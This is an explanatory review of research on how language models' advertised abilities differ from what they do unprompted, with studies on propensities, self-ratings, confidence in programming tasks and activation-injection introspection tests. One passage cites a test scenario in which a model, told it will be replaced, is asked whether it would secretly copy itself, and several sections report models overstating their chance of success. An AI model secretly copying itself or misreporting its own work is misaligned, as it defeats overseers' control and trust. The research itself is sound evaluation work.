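# Whether language models use the abilities they claim when a task calls for them

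## Having an ability and using it

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. Its developer first trains it on a very large body of writing, then teaches it to follow instructions and behave as an assistant. This second stage, called post-training, usually involves showing the model good answers and rewarding the better of its own attempts. Companies sell the resulting assistants for office work, programming and research, with claims that they can, for example, spot errors or resist manipulation. Users mostly need such abilities in the middle of some other task, when nobody has asked for them, and a model may not use an ability there even if it shows that ability on request.

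Suppose a sales manager asks an assistant whether it can find duplicated records, and it says it can. She pastes in a table in which a block of forty rows appears twice and asks for the duplicates. It lists all forty. In a new conversation, she pastes in a different table that also has a repeated block and asks for total sales by region. The assistant counts the repeated rows twice, so its totals are too high, and it doesn't mention the duplicates.

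The direct request established a capability, which is what a model can do when somebody directly asks it to do a task under good conditions. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) describes a capability roughly as what a model would usually succeed at if it tried. A propensity is what a model tends to do when the instructions leave the choice to it. A model can have a capability without the propensity to use it. The paper's example is a model that knows how to instruct somebody in building a bioweapon but refrains. The manager's assistant can find duplicates but, judging by this case, doesn't tend to look for them.

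Duplicate-finding was also an advertised ability, because the assistant had claimed it. Catching the repeated rows while totalling sales would have been unprompted use, because the instructions didn't mention them. The prompting gap is the success rate when the instructions tell a model to use an ability, minus the rate when they don't. Suppose the manager ran the totals 100 times with an added sentence about checking for duplicates and 100 times without it. If the assistant caught the repeated rows 95 times with the sentence and 20 times without it, the gap would be 75 percentage points. The one failure she saw doesn't establish a gap. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) points out that a single failed item can come from accidental instability in the output, ambiguous wording or a mistake in reading the answer.

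*Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) reports a gap of this kind in models' restraint in giving advice, measured by a graded score instead of a success rate. The researchers gave each model 30 scenarios under an ordinary support prompt, then under the same prompt with an added instruction to reflect and validate and not to advise unless asked. Another model scored the replies. GPT-4o, from 2024, rose from 4.13 to 8.33, and GPT-5, from 2025, rose from 5.91 to 9.32. One sentence seems unlikely to teach a missing skill, so the models were presumably capable of this restraint all along. But the added sentence described the behavior being scored, so the result doesn't show whether either model could have worked out for itself that the person wanted someone to listen.

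A large gap between what a model can do and what it does matters when the task calls for the ability, but it isn't always a defect. In *Learned but Not Expressed* (2026), three models from late 2025 produced 300 stories and solutions to problems, and none resolved the difficulty through divine intervention, unexplained coincidence or anything else outside ordinary cause and effect. When asked for such endings, the same models wrote them 80% to 87% of the time. Few users would want these endings without asking for them.

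### Who makes the claim

An assistant's own statement is the easiest evidence to get. The model produces the words "I can find duplicates" by the same prediction process as everything else it writes, and post-training may have made them likely whether or not anyone checked them against the model's work. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young similarly point out that using questionnaires to ask a model how it would behave involves assuming that the model can accurately report its conduct in situations it isn't in, and that it tends to do so.

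A developer's claim usually rests on some test, and errors in the claim tend to concern the test's conditions. In *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) list what an evaluation needs to specify, including the exact system and version, the tools and computing budget available to it, and how the tester turned each problem into a prompt. A company may have measured duplicate detection with a code tool and a large computing budget, while the manager's subscription includes neither. Carro and colleagues also warn that governments without well-designed evaluations risk relying on selectively reported information.

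Some developers report a model's tendencies separately from its abilities. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a risk report on a code-writing model, distinguishes the tasks a model can complete from the behaviours it may exhibit while completing them, but it includes only one assessment of such behaviours, on outputs that contradict what the model has learned. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models makes the same distinction. According to *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice Key Takeaways*, a summary by the law firm BCLP, the code counts offensive cyber skill among the risky capabilities and unreliable performance among the risky propensities.

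A published test score can be correct and still measure a different task from the one at work. In a test of error detection, the model is asked to find errors, but the manager asked only for totals. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) states that evaluations before deployment often fail to predict performance at work, partly because models' strengths and weaknesses aren't where people intuitively expect them to be.

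In *Capability Is Not Propensity*, Shah, Kartik and Karkar (2026) tested language models on civic disputes such as a bike-lane redesign. Claude Haiku and Claude Sonnet scored at or near the maximum when the instructions asked for a fair compromise. The researchers then compared two requests for a persuasive statement, one asking for openness about the other side's strongest concern and the other for sharp framing and brief caveats. On a five-point scale for preserving dissenting views, Haiku scored 5.0 with the first request and 2.8 with the second, while GPT-5.4 fell from 5.0 to 3.2. The study is a pilot with ten synthetic scenarios and a Claude model as the main judge. Some of the drop is obedience, since the user had asked for less space for the opposition, but nobody could have predicted it from the near-perfect compromise scores.

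### From the claim to its use

Between "I can find duplicates" and a correct sales total lie five steps.

1. The ability exists: the model can tell a copied block from separate sales that happen to look alike.
2. Something in the task triggers it. The request says nothing about duplicates, so the trigger has to come from the table.
3. The model spends enough effort. Comparing rows is extra work, and a total comes out without it.
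4. The model reports what it found.
5. Action follows: the model leaves the copied block out of the sum, or stops and asks.

To somebody who reads only the totals, a failure at any of these steps looks the same: a number that is too high.

The effort step depends heavily on the chain of thought, the reasoning text that many models write before an answer, because models do some of their computing by writing it. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) cites theoretical work showing that a model that answers directly cannot solve many problems that require a sequence of operations, and that each written step extends what it can compute. Developers give reasoning models further post-training on worked examples and on problems with checkable answers. Such a model can succeed at a task it would otherwise fail just by writing a longer chain of thought.

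Triggers are rarer when models work as agents. An agent is a model that uses tools over many steps, for example to search files or run code. The software around it, called the scaffold, gives it information and carries out its commands. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young contrast a questionnaire item with the raw input an agent might receive in an office. In the questionnaire, the model reads that it will be replaced tomorrow and has to answer whether it would secretly copy itself. The agent gets the same news in a cheerful email about an upgrade, which is mixed in with lunch plans, a fire safety policy and a list of files, and isn't marked as important.

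Because the output alone doesn't show which step failed, one method is to supply the earlier results by hand. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026) does this for models that process images as well as text. It compares a model's success on a task when it receives no help, correct answers to the preceding subtasks, or false ones. The manager could similarly tell the assistant which rows repeat. If the total is still too high, the problem is in acting on that information, and if the total is correct, the problem was in an earlier step.

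Researchers can also look inside a model for information it doesn't report. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026) uses a probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's internal states, to judge whether a proposed answer to a planning problem is valid. It then compares the probe's judgments with the ones the models wrote. The probe was right 66% of the time on average, and the written judgments 50%. In 32.0% of samples the probe was right and the model's output was wrong, but random guessing would produce about 25%, because it would be right in half of the cases where the output was wrong. The difference in accuracy is better evidence, especially on one task where the probe reached 88%. It suggests that the models held information about validity that their answers didn't use.

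Early failures also hide later ones. In *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (2026), weaker agents mostly failed at using tools and planning, so they seldom got far enough in the tests to show whether they had common sense. GPT-4o, for instance, had to find high-priority support tickets but entered "high" in the status field. The stronger agents got past such problems and failed mainly at inferring things from context. Better models may therefore still fail, but at a later step.

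### Competence and performance

Cognitive scientists describe part of this with the distinction between performance and competence, which goes back to the linguist Noam Chomsky in 1965. Millière and Rathkopf define performance as how closely behaviour matches a standard of success on a task, and competence as the capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student can perform well without competence by cheating, or know the material and still fail because of nerves.

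Millière and Rathkopf argue that the second direction gets less attention for language models, and they describe an experiment by Hu and Frank that illustrates it. Researchers can test a model's grammar by showing it "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied" and asking which is better English, or by checking which sentence it assigns the higher probability. The probabilities often reveal more grammatical sensitivity than the answers do, because answering a question about grammar takes more than tracking grammar. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) presents the distinction as a guard against both reading human-like tendencies into a model's output too easily and dismissing a capacity because it doesn't appear in a recognisably human way.

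Capability is close to competence, but propensity has no clear counterpart in the older pair. The comparison with the nervous student fails here because the student tries and fails, while the assistant with the sales table may never have started looking for duplicates. A test that removed every obstacle to finding them would not detect this.

An assistant could also resemble the cheating student. If it warned of possible duplicates in every table, it would have been right about the manager's table without comparing any rows.

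### When a tendency is too strong

More capability helps, or at least does no harm. A model that is better at finding duplicates, for example, is better at every task that calls for finding them. But a stronger tendency to raise queries helps only up to a point, because an assistant that questions every table, including clean ones, makes the real warnings hard to spot and soon becomes useless.

Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, built this difference into a measurement. The standard model of a capability, which comes from the theory of educational testing, gives the probability of success on an item as

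$$P = \sigma(a(\theta - b)),$$

where $\theta$ is the test-taker's ability, $b$ the item's difficulty and $a$ the steepness of the curve. The function $\sigma$ rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and equals one half when ability matches difficulty. For a propensity they multiply two such curves:

$$P = A\,\sigma(a(\theta - b_l))\,\sigma(a(b_u - \theta)).$$

Here $\theta$ is the strength of the tendency, and success is likely only in the "ideal band" between a lower limit $b_l$ and an upper limit $b_u$. The factor $A$ scales the curve so that it peaks at 1 in the middle of the band, and a further adjustment makes the curve steeper for narrow bands, which keeps the probability near one half at the limits. If the upper limit goes to infinity, the second curve equals 1 everywhere and the formula reduces to the one for capabilities, so a capability is a special case with no upper limit.

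The width of the band depends on the task. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues imagine a system that prefers red and must pick the pot with more money. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue one $101, even a slight preference for red leads the system to pick the wrong pot, but if the blue pot holds $200, it still picks correctly with a much stronger preference.

To place real models on such scales, they wrote about 250 multiple-choice questions for each of four tendencies and had GPT-4.1 estimate the band for every question. They kept the questions easy so that skill wouldn't decide the answers. Twelve models from 2024 and 2025 answered the questions first with no system prompt, to measure their defaults, and then under seven prompts that pushed from one extreme (−3) to the other (+3). Default risk scores ranged from −2.79 (strongly risk-seeking) for Llama 3.2 to 1.10 for a small DeepSeek model.

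The scale closest to the silent spreadsheet example measures ultracrepidarianism, the habit of pronouncing on things one doesn't know, with excessive reserve at the other end. By default, models scored between −0.71 and 0.64, so none was extreme. Most models closely followed prompts that pushed them along the scale. On this scale and most of the others, the correlation between the level in the prompt and the level measured was 0.9 or more. A model's default is therefore a poor guide to how it can behave when instructed. There were exceptions, such as Llama 3.2, which stayed on the reserved side even when prompts urged it to overreach.

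Once a model's capabilities are known, adding propensities has so far improved predictions of its success only a little. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues trained a classifier to predict whether a model would get a question right, using 360 questions, half of which had no answer in the accompanying text. Adding each question's ultracrepidarianism band to 18 ratings of its capability demands raised accuracy by about 0.02, on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On six existing benchmarks not designed around a propensity, the gain was 0.019 when the classifier hadn't seen the benchmark in training, and indistinguishable from zero when it had. Propensities probably have little effect on success at exam-style questions. The researchers expect them to matter more in long tasks for agents, which they haven't yet tested.

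*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026), by a team that includes some of the same researchers, extends the method from four scales to 28. It provides definitions and test questions for traits from risk aversion to narcissism, but does not yet report measurements of any model. The bands are still rough. When a model re-estimated them without seeing the intended values, it matched both limits exactly for 30.5% of the questions and came within one level on both for 83.2%. None of the 28 scales is specifically about checking work unasked, though conscientiousness and ultracrepidarianism (giving opinions beyond one's knowledge) are the closest.

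## What models say they can do, and how well it predicts what they do

Developers publish documents on how their assistants should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for its model, Claude. Parts of these documents bear on checking work unasked. For *Self-reported archetypes and behavioral failures in Large Language Models* (Prama, Beauregard and colleagues, 2026), two annotators went through these and similar documents from other developers and matched each characteristic they found to one of 464 pairs of opposite traits, such as obedient and rebellious. In Anthropic's constitution, they identified "genuinely helpful", "attentive to user wellbeing" and "forthright". "Forthright" comes closest to promising that the model will use an ability unprompted, since a forthright adviser mentions a problem without being asked.

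In OpenAI's text the annotators often recorded obedience, in phrases such as "obey user and developer instructions", and they summed up the assistant's autonomy as autonomy within scope. By that standard, the duplicates in the sales table are the assistant's responsibility if its task is to give the manager correct totals, but hers if the task is to add up the rows.

Across the developers, the most common traits were knowledge (26 mentions), competence (25), obedience (25), analytical thinking (20) and transparency (18). Attentiveness had 12 mentions. In the trait list, interrupting is the opposite of attentiveness, though the manager needed an assistant attentive enough to interrupt.

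It's hard to hold a developer to words like these, because they don't specify a task or a success rate. Some developers do publish figures; Meta, for example, reports an "honesty rate of 89.1%". But a model that answers a tester's questions honestly may still not mention a problem nobody asked about.

Prama and colleagues also had 22 models rate themselves from 0 to 100 on every trait pair. The instructions asked for typical behaviour rather than theoretical capability, so the ratings are claims about what the models tend to do. The closed commercial models, up to GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, gave coherent self-portraits that most resembled fictional characters such as Data, the android in *Star Trek*. The researchers point out that these portraits fit badly with known failures, since models that claim precision make things up and models that claim obedience go wrong as agents. They conclude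 that the training that shapes a model's behaviour also shapes its self-ratings, so the ratings are not a neutral measurement of that behaviour.

### Predicting success

A model's prediction that it will get a particular task right is easier to check than its claim to be precise. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) gave models 1,140 short programming tasks. In one prompt, they asked the model for the probability that it would solve the task in a single attempt, and warned that a failure later would be a very costly mistake. In a separate prompt, they asked it to do the task.

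The researchers scored the predictions in two ways. Overconfidence is the average predicted probability minus the actual success rate:

$$\text{overconfidence} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat{p}_i - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i,$$

where $\hat{p}_i$ is the prediction for task $i$, and $y_i$ is 1 if the model solved it and 0 if it didn't. Discrimination is how well the predictions separate the tasks a model can do from those it can't. Its measure is the chance that a randomly chosen solved task had a higher prediction than a randomly chosen failed one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

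A model can do well on either measure and badly on the other. Suppose the manager's assistant gives itself an 80% chance on each of ten tables and gets eight right. It isn't overconfident, but its predictions don't help the manager decide which tables to check. If it had said 95% for the eight it got right and 90% for the other two, it would have been overconfident by 14 percentage points, but she could have found both bad tables by checking the two with the lowest estimates.

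Every model in the experiment was overconfident, and most discriminated better than chance. Larger and newer Llama and GPT models were no better on either measure. More capable Claude models did better on both, but most Claude models still discriminated worse than several Llama and GPT models. Barkan and colleagues had to switch off the reasoning models' hidden chain of thought, because a model could otherwise have solved the whole task there before giving its "prediction", so the models made these estimates without any working.

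A bad estimate of ability does the most harm when a model uses it to decide whether to act. In a second experiment, each model was offered nine programming contracts in a row and could accept or decline each one. It earned a dollar for a correct solution and lost a dollar for a wrong one. The researchers chose tasks so that the model could solve half of them, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average. Accepting only the solvable ones would earn an average of 50 cents per contract offered. After each accepted contract, the model learned whether it had succeeded, and the researchers prompted it to treat past failures as a sign of overconfidence.

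GPT-4.1 barely changed its estimates, kept accepting too many contracts and made roughly no profit. Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half by the fifth contract, and its profits rose. It had become more cautious but no better at telling which contracts it could do. The models' choices were close to rational given their own estimates: they generally accepted a contract when their stated chance of success was above some threshold and declined it below. Their mistakes came from the estimates, which stayed too high for every model even after repeated failures.

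In a test by Barkan and colleagues, models mostly did not get better at estimating their chance of success as they worked through a long task. The researchers gave ten models, the newest of them GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, 499 software repairs from a benchmark called SWE-bench Verified. Each model could make up to 70 tool calls, such as running a command, and estimated its chance of success after each one. The researchers had expected these estimates to improve as the models gained information. Instead, all the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident, and only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the test, became much less overconfident.

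In the Sonnet models, discrimination rose early and then fell below its starting value. Their confidence climbed quickly on the repairs they would eventually get right and slowly on the ones they would get wrong, so by the end their estimates were high for both. In most OpenAI models, discrimination improved step by step. When the models reflected on their submitted work, only four of the ten discriminated significantly better than they had after the first call. The reasoning models did no better than the others, even though they could use their chain of thought here.

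A repair counted as successful in this experiment if it passed the benchmark's tests. If the tests rejected some correct repairs, the model would look more overconfident than it was. Correcting for this might narrow the gap between confidence and success somewhat, but it wouldn't obviously explain why confidence grew during the work.

### Judging finished work

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, ran a similar study on 100 harder repairs from SWE-bench Pro, using three models that were at the frontier in early 2026. One agent wrote each repair, and a second agent, built on the same model, estimated the chance that it was correct. The second agent could read the code but couldn't run it. The table gives the average estimates, in percent, made during and after the work.

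| Model | Quarter of the way | Halfway | Three quarters | Finished | Actual success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 67 | 63 | 47 | 73 | 35 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87 | 80 | 67 | 77 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 58 | 37 | 17 | 61 | 27 |

All three models' estimates for finished work were more than twice their actual success rates, and Gemini's were more than three times its actual rate. Before any work began, Gemini's average estimate was 99%.

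The fall in confidence during the work mostly didn't help predict which repairs would fail. Average confidence fell about as much on repairs that succeeded as on repairs that failed, and the two averages stayed within five points of each other. Barkan and colleagues saw confidence rise instead in the Sonnet models, but they used different models and tasks, and took their estimates from the model doing the work rather than from an onlooker, as here. Both studies found overconfidence about the outcome, but the direction in which confidence moves during the work seems to depend on the set-up.

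Confidence jumped when a judge saw a complete repair. Kaddour and colleagues suspect that a plausible-looking repair leads the judge to overlook how hard the task is. In one case, a browser needed support for a new dark-mode setting. The judge that saw only the task estimated a 45% chance of success and named the main risk as knowing the setting's exact internal name. The judge that saw the repair cited its logic and estimated 82%, but the repair failed. In all three models, estimates made before the work separated successes from failures slightly better than estimates made afterwards, but with 100 tasks none of the differences was statistically significant.

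When the researchers told some judges to look for bugs before giving an estimate, fewer failed repairs received high estimates. Across all three models, the share of failed repairs given 70% or more fell from 72% to 45%. In one case, a repair to a library catalogue had added a missing field to a list, and a judge with the ordinary instructions gave it an 85% chance of working. A judge told to look for bugs correctly found that another part of the program would still drop the field, and gave it 25%.

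Part of that improvement came from lower estimates for all repairs, good or bad. With GPT-5.2-Codex, the bug-hunting instruction lowered estimates by about the same amount for good repairs (11 points) and bad ones (12 points), so it didn't help the model tell them apart. With Gemini, estimates fell 5 points for good repairs and 18 for bad ones, and with Claude they fell 8 and 16. The larger drops for bad repairs suggest that these two judges could find more faults than they usually looked for, although neither difference is statistically significant. If the differences are real, they show a prompting gap even in a task that already asked for a review.

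Favouritism towards a model's own work doesn't explain the overconfidence. GPT-5.2-Codex rated its own repairs 23 points higher, but Gemini rated GPT's repairs 19 points higher than its own, and estimates were too high in every combination. Asking several models wouldn't have helped the user much. In 87% of cases, all three models agreed before the work began on whether a repair would succeed, but only 13% of those agreements were correct.

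### Describing habits

Many of the claims models make are about their habits rather than their success at a particular task. For example, a model may claim that it's cautious or that it doesn't pad its answers. Earlier studies tested such self-descriptions with personality questionnaires written for people, and the answers didn't predict behaviour. But this may be because human traits don't describe language models well.

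In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) gave 25 models a 300-item questionnaire about things assistants are known to do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unwanted disclaimers. Each model answered every item 30 times. The answers fell into five groups, which Contreras named responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. The questionnaire was good by the usual standards. Each model gave stable answers, and the five groups reappeared when the analysis used only half the data or left out any one developer's models, apart from one weak result for verbosity.

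To see how the models behaved, Contreras wrote 20 ordinary user requests that invited the behaviours without requiring them, and collected five replies from each model to each request, 2,500 in all. Three language models rated all 2,500 replies for the same five traits, and 151 people rated 300 of them. Contreras used the ratings to test whether models that described themselves as, for instance, more guarded than others also seemed more guarded to the raters.

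The models' self-descriptions mostly didn't match human ratings. The average correlation between the two was .09, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, with a 95% interval from −.07 to .18. Noise in the human ratings can't explain a figure this low, because Contreras estimated that the ratings were consistent enough for an accurate self-description to reach a correlation between .55 and .78, depending on the trait. People and the model judges also agreed with each other fairly well, at .51.

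Guardedness is the most telling failure because the human ratings were most consistent there, yet the models' self-descriptions correlated with them at −.14. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than the average model, while people rated it almost two standard deviations above average. Contreras hypothesizes that this mismatch arises because training rewards models for describing themselves as careful whether or not they are.

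Verbosity was the exception, with a correlation of .40, but the evidence is weak because with only 25 models the interval runs from −.18 to .70. Self-described verbosity was only slightly correlated with the number of words in the replies (.12), and more strongly with how often a model offered further help that nobody had requested (.35, with an interval just above zero). This is the closest any result in the study comes to showing a model predicting what it will volunteer, though offering to make a chart is very different from warning about duplicated rows.

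The question format also mattered. Sixty of the 300 items described a scenario and gave four possible responses, and the rest were statements to agree or disagree with. When Contreras ranked the models by each type of item, the two rankings were unrelated, even for items about the same habit. Even without checking the models' replies, this means at least one of the formats must be a poor guide to behaviour.

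For responsiveness, which covers adapting to the user and engaging with the request, self-descriptions correlated .53 with model judges' ratings but only .18 with human ratings. A developer who used model judges because they are much cheaper than hiring people would have overestimated how well self-descriptions match human ratings. The difference between the correlations is only just statistically significant in a single test (p = .042), so the finding needs to be replicated. If it is, models may share an idea of what a good assistant sounds like that people don't entirely share.

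### Predicting one's own answers

*Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026) presents a benchmark of questions about whether a particular edit to a prompt would change the model's answer. The questions cover mathematics, programming, safety and social bias. Anyone can check the result by running both versions of the prompt, which leaves less room for argument than a questionnaire, where people can disagree about what "cautious" means.

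In one of the researchers' examples, a school math problem, Grace weighs 125 pounds and Alex weighs 2 pounds less than four times as much. The task is to find their combined weight. Alex weighs 498 pounds, so the answer is 623. An edited version adds a note that Alex's recorded weight in the dataset is 497 pounds. The researchers showed both versions to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 and asked whether the note would change their answer. All three answered that it wouldn't, because they would rely on the arithmetic and disregard the note.

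When the researchers ran the edited problem ten times with each model, GPT-5.5 answered 622 in nine runs and Gemini in all ten. Claude answered 622 in three, which counts as a correct prediction because the benchmark goes by the majority of runs. Using the recorded weight isn't absurd, and the models noticed the conflict while solving the problem, as they had implied they would. But they then handled it differently than they had predicted. A model's claim that it ignored a biasing note needs the same kind of check.

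Models also make the opposite mistake. In another example, a prompt asked how many hours a jigsaw puzzle would take and told the model to give a smaller number than the calculation suggested. Claude Opus 4.7 predicted that removing this instruction would affect its answer more than removing any other part of the prompt. It had ignored the instruction in all five runs, and removing it made no difference. The part that mattered was the request for an answer in hours, without which the model usually answered in minutes. In both examples, a sensible outsider might have made the same prediction from reading the prompt, so the models may have been reasoning about a typical assistant rather than reporting anything specific to themselves.

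Simple accuracy would flatter many models on this benchmark. If edits change a model's answer only 5% of the time, it can score 95% by always predicting no change. Zeng and colleagues therefore subtract the score of a dummy predictor, which knows the model's overall tendencies but nothing about the individual question:

$$\text{skill} = \text{score} - \text{dummy score}.$$

A skill of 0 means that the model's answers about itself add no predictive information beyond those overall tendencies. DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest average skill of the 18 models, at 0.147 across nine kinds of question. General ability did not predict the ranking well. On the yes-or-no question about edits, some small and mid-sized models beat several stronger ones. Letting a model reason before answering helped in some families and hurt in others.

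The researchers also trained models to predict their own behavior. They generated edits to prompts from about 100 other datasets, recorded what each model did, and rewarded it for correct predictions. Training on a mixture of question types raised average skill in all three open-weight models they tried (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B), on subject matter left out of the training. Training on one type of question often helped with others. Examples from long agent-style conversations were less reliable as training data, improving two of the models on the benchmark but making Qwen3-8B worse.

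But these better predictions may come largely from general knowledge about how language models react to edits, rather than from self-knowledge. A model with a private view of its own workings should predict itself better than another model can. Yet when the researchers trained Llama and Qwen to predict both themselves and each other, Qwen could predict Llama's answers better than Llama did. The evidence is mixed, because Qwen and GPT-OSS did show an advantage in predicting themselves. General knowledge would still be useful to somebody who wants a warning before changing a prompt, although Zeng and colleagues caution that acting on an unreliable self-report can be worse than having none.

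### Noticing tampering inside the model

Some of the claims models make are about what is happening inside them as they write. These claims are difficult to check because models are trained on many human descriptions of inner life and can produce a convincing one whether or not it corresponds to anything. Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, addressed this problem by changing the internal states of Anthropic's Claude models and then asking the models about them.

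As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Lindsey recorded the activations that followed the request "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for similar requests about other words. The difference was a pattern that represents bread. Lindsey added such patterns to the model's activations in a separate conversation, where the model was told that researchers might inject thoughts and was asked whether it detected one.

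Claude Opus 4.1, a 2025 model, noticed the injection and named the concept in about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and location in the network. In 100 trials with no injection, it never claimed to notice one. It also reported the injection before writing anything related to the concept, so it couldn't have worked this out from its own output. Lindsey tested whether injections make the model more inclined to answer yes to anything by injecting the same patterns during unrelated questions whose usual answer was no. The model still answered no.

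Detection depended heavily on the explanation in the prompt. When the question was only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", 2 of 50 responses (4%) suggested that the model was aware of the injection, compared with the 20% above. Post-training also mattered. Models trained only on text prediction often reported injections that hadn't happened, and so did some versions of Claude that Anthropic had trained to avoid refusals.

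Another of Lindsey's experiments came closer to unprompted use. Lindsey put an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's own reply, then asked whether the model had meant to write it. The model normally said it was an accident. When Lindsey also injected the pattern for bread into the activations from before the reply, the model more often accepted the word as intended and made up a reason for it. Its answer therefore seems to depend on its earlier internal state, not only on whether the word fits the conversation. The invented reason shows that much of a self-report can be made up even when part of it has a real internal cause.

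Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (*Can LLMs Introspect?*, 2026) argue that a model might pass Lindsey's test without looking inward, just by detecting any irregularity. They added a condition in which they left the activations unchanged but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a certain concept. A model that can inspect its internal states should be able to distinguish such a prompt from an injection into its activations.

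The test used open-weight models from Meta, Google and Alibaba because nobody outside Anthropic can alter Claude's activations. Llama-3.1-70B and Gemma-3-27B first reproduced the original result. They seldom reported tampering where there was none, and they detected a fair share of the injections. But they also reported an injection when the manipulation was only in the prompt. That alone isn't very damaging, because their only other option was to report no tampering at all.

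The more important test asked the models to choose between three options: a manipulated prompt, a manipulated internal state, or neither. Llama performed near chance and chose the internal state too often. Gemma mostly chose neither. Qwen2.5-72B, which had reported almost nothing in the simpler test, couldn't tell the two manipulations apart. These results show that a model can pass the original test without being able to tell whether its prompt or its internal state was manipulated. They don't show that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, which did best in the original study, would also fail, because the models tested here are older and weaker.

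Singh and colleagues found a similar weakness in a different kind of introspection experiment, in which researchers sort sentences into two classes according to a model's own activations, show the model some examples, and ask it to classify new sentences. Models do better than chance, but they may not need awareness of their internal states to do so. The activations partly reflected what the sentences were about, such as whether they described something unethical, and a model can infer that from the text. When Singh and colleagues shuffled the labels to break this link, accuracy fell close to what a model would get by always choosing the more common class.

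They also object on principle that a model can compute an answer from its activations without introspecting, as it does when it labels a film review as positive. Under their strict definition, introspection means that one process represents another in the same system, which behavioural tests alone cannot establish. Most users don't need a model to meet that definition. Someone whose prompt has been tampered with would benefit from a general warning, whatever process produced it.

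How readily a model reports an injected concept depends only partly on how much it detects. Singh and colleagues cite work on Gemma-3-27B in which Macar and colleagues added one fixed adjustment to the model's activations. Reports of detected injections improved by about 75% for concepts that weren't used to choose the adjustment, while most of the underlying computation stayed the same. Gemma had apparently been detecting many injections without reporting them.

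## How the gap between ability and use is measured

The injection experiments on Gemma suggest that detecting a problem is different from reporting it, so a good measurement of the prompting gap has to separate the two. Most measurements start with a paired test. Researchers plant a flaw in a sound input and give the flawed version to a model in two separate conversations, once without comment and once with an instruction to check for errors. They then grade whether each answer names the flaw.

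*Don't Take the Premise for Granted* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) used this design for PCBench, a benchmark of 1,200 mathematics problems. In one example, a library has 50 books, half in English, 10% in German and the rest in Spanish, so 20 are in Spanish. The flawed version adds a statement that 20% of the books are in German. A model fails if it silently uses either figure for German and answers 20 or 15. To pass, it has to identify the contradiction and explain it clearly. Both conditions use the same flawed problem, so a difference in results can't come from one set being harder.

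Researchers can express the gap as a difference or as a ratio:

$$\text{gap} = p_{\text{told}} - p_{\text{untold}}, \qquad \text{ratio} = \frac{p_{\text{untold}}}{p_{\text{told}}},$$

where $p$ is the share of flawed inputs in which the model names the flaw. GPT-4.1, from 2025, named 28.2% of PCBench's flaws without the instruction and 73.2% with it, for a gap of 45 points and a ratio of 0.39.

The ratio gives the share of an ability that a model uses unprompted only if the instruction brings out everything the model can do. If a better instruction had raised the second figure to 90%, the ratio would have fallen to 0.31, although the model's unprompted behaviour would be the same. The ratio also doesn't show how much ability there is, since a model that goes from 4% to 8% has the same ratio as one that goes from 45% to 90%. The difference between the two rates separates those models, but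 it makes the first look good because a model that can barely find flaws can't have a large gap. A reader therefore needs both rates as well as the ratio or the difference.

### Better detection or more complaints

Telling a model to check for flaws can make it flag more inputs of every kind, so a higher detection rate doesn't always show an unused skill. A hypothetical model might flag 20% of flawed inputs without the instruction and 75% with it, while the share of sound inputs it flags rises from 2% to 30%. The 55-point gap could then come from a greater tendency to flag any input. PCBench can't detect this, because it uses the sound originals only as a baseline for answer length, and none of its four measures counts false alarms.

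Signal detection theory, a method from psychophysics, separates the two effects. It treats every input as giving the model some evidence that something is wrong. Flawed inputs give more on average, but the amount varies, so some sound inputs look more suspicious than some flawed ones. The model reports a problem when the evidence passes its response threshold.

Sensitivity, written $d'$, is the distance between the average evidence from flawed inputs and the average from sound ones, measured in units of their spread. Researchers calculate it from the hit rate $H$ (the share of flawed inputs the model flags) and the false-alarm rate $F$ (the share of sound inputs it flags):

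$$d' = z(H) - z(F).$$

The function $z$ turns a rate into a position on the standard bell curve, namely the point with that share of the curve below it. So $z(50\%)$ is 0, $z(84\%)$ is about 1 and $z(16\%)$ is about −1. A second formula locates the response threshold relative to the midpoint between the two averages:

$$c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)].$$

A positive $c$ means that the model is reluctant to report problems, and a negative one that it reports them readily.

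The invented model's sensitivity is about 1.2 both without the instruction, $-0.84 - (-2.05)$, and with it, $0.67 - (-0.52)$. The last row of the table changes only the false-alarm rate under the instruction.

| Condition | Hits | False alarms | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 20% | 2% | 1.21 | 1.45 |
| Told to check | 75% | 30% | 1.20 | −0.08 |
| Told to check, fewer false alarms | 75% | 5% | 2.32 | 0.49 |

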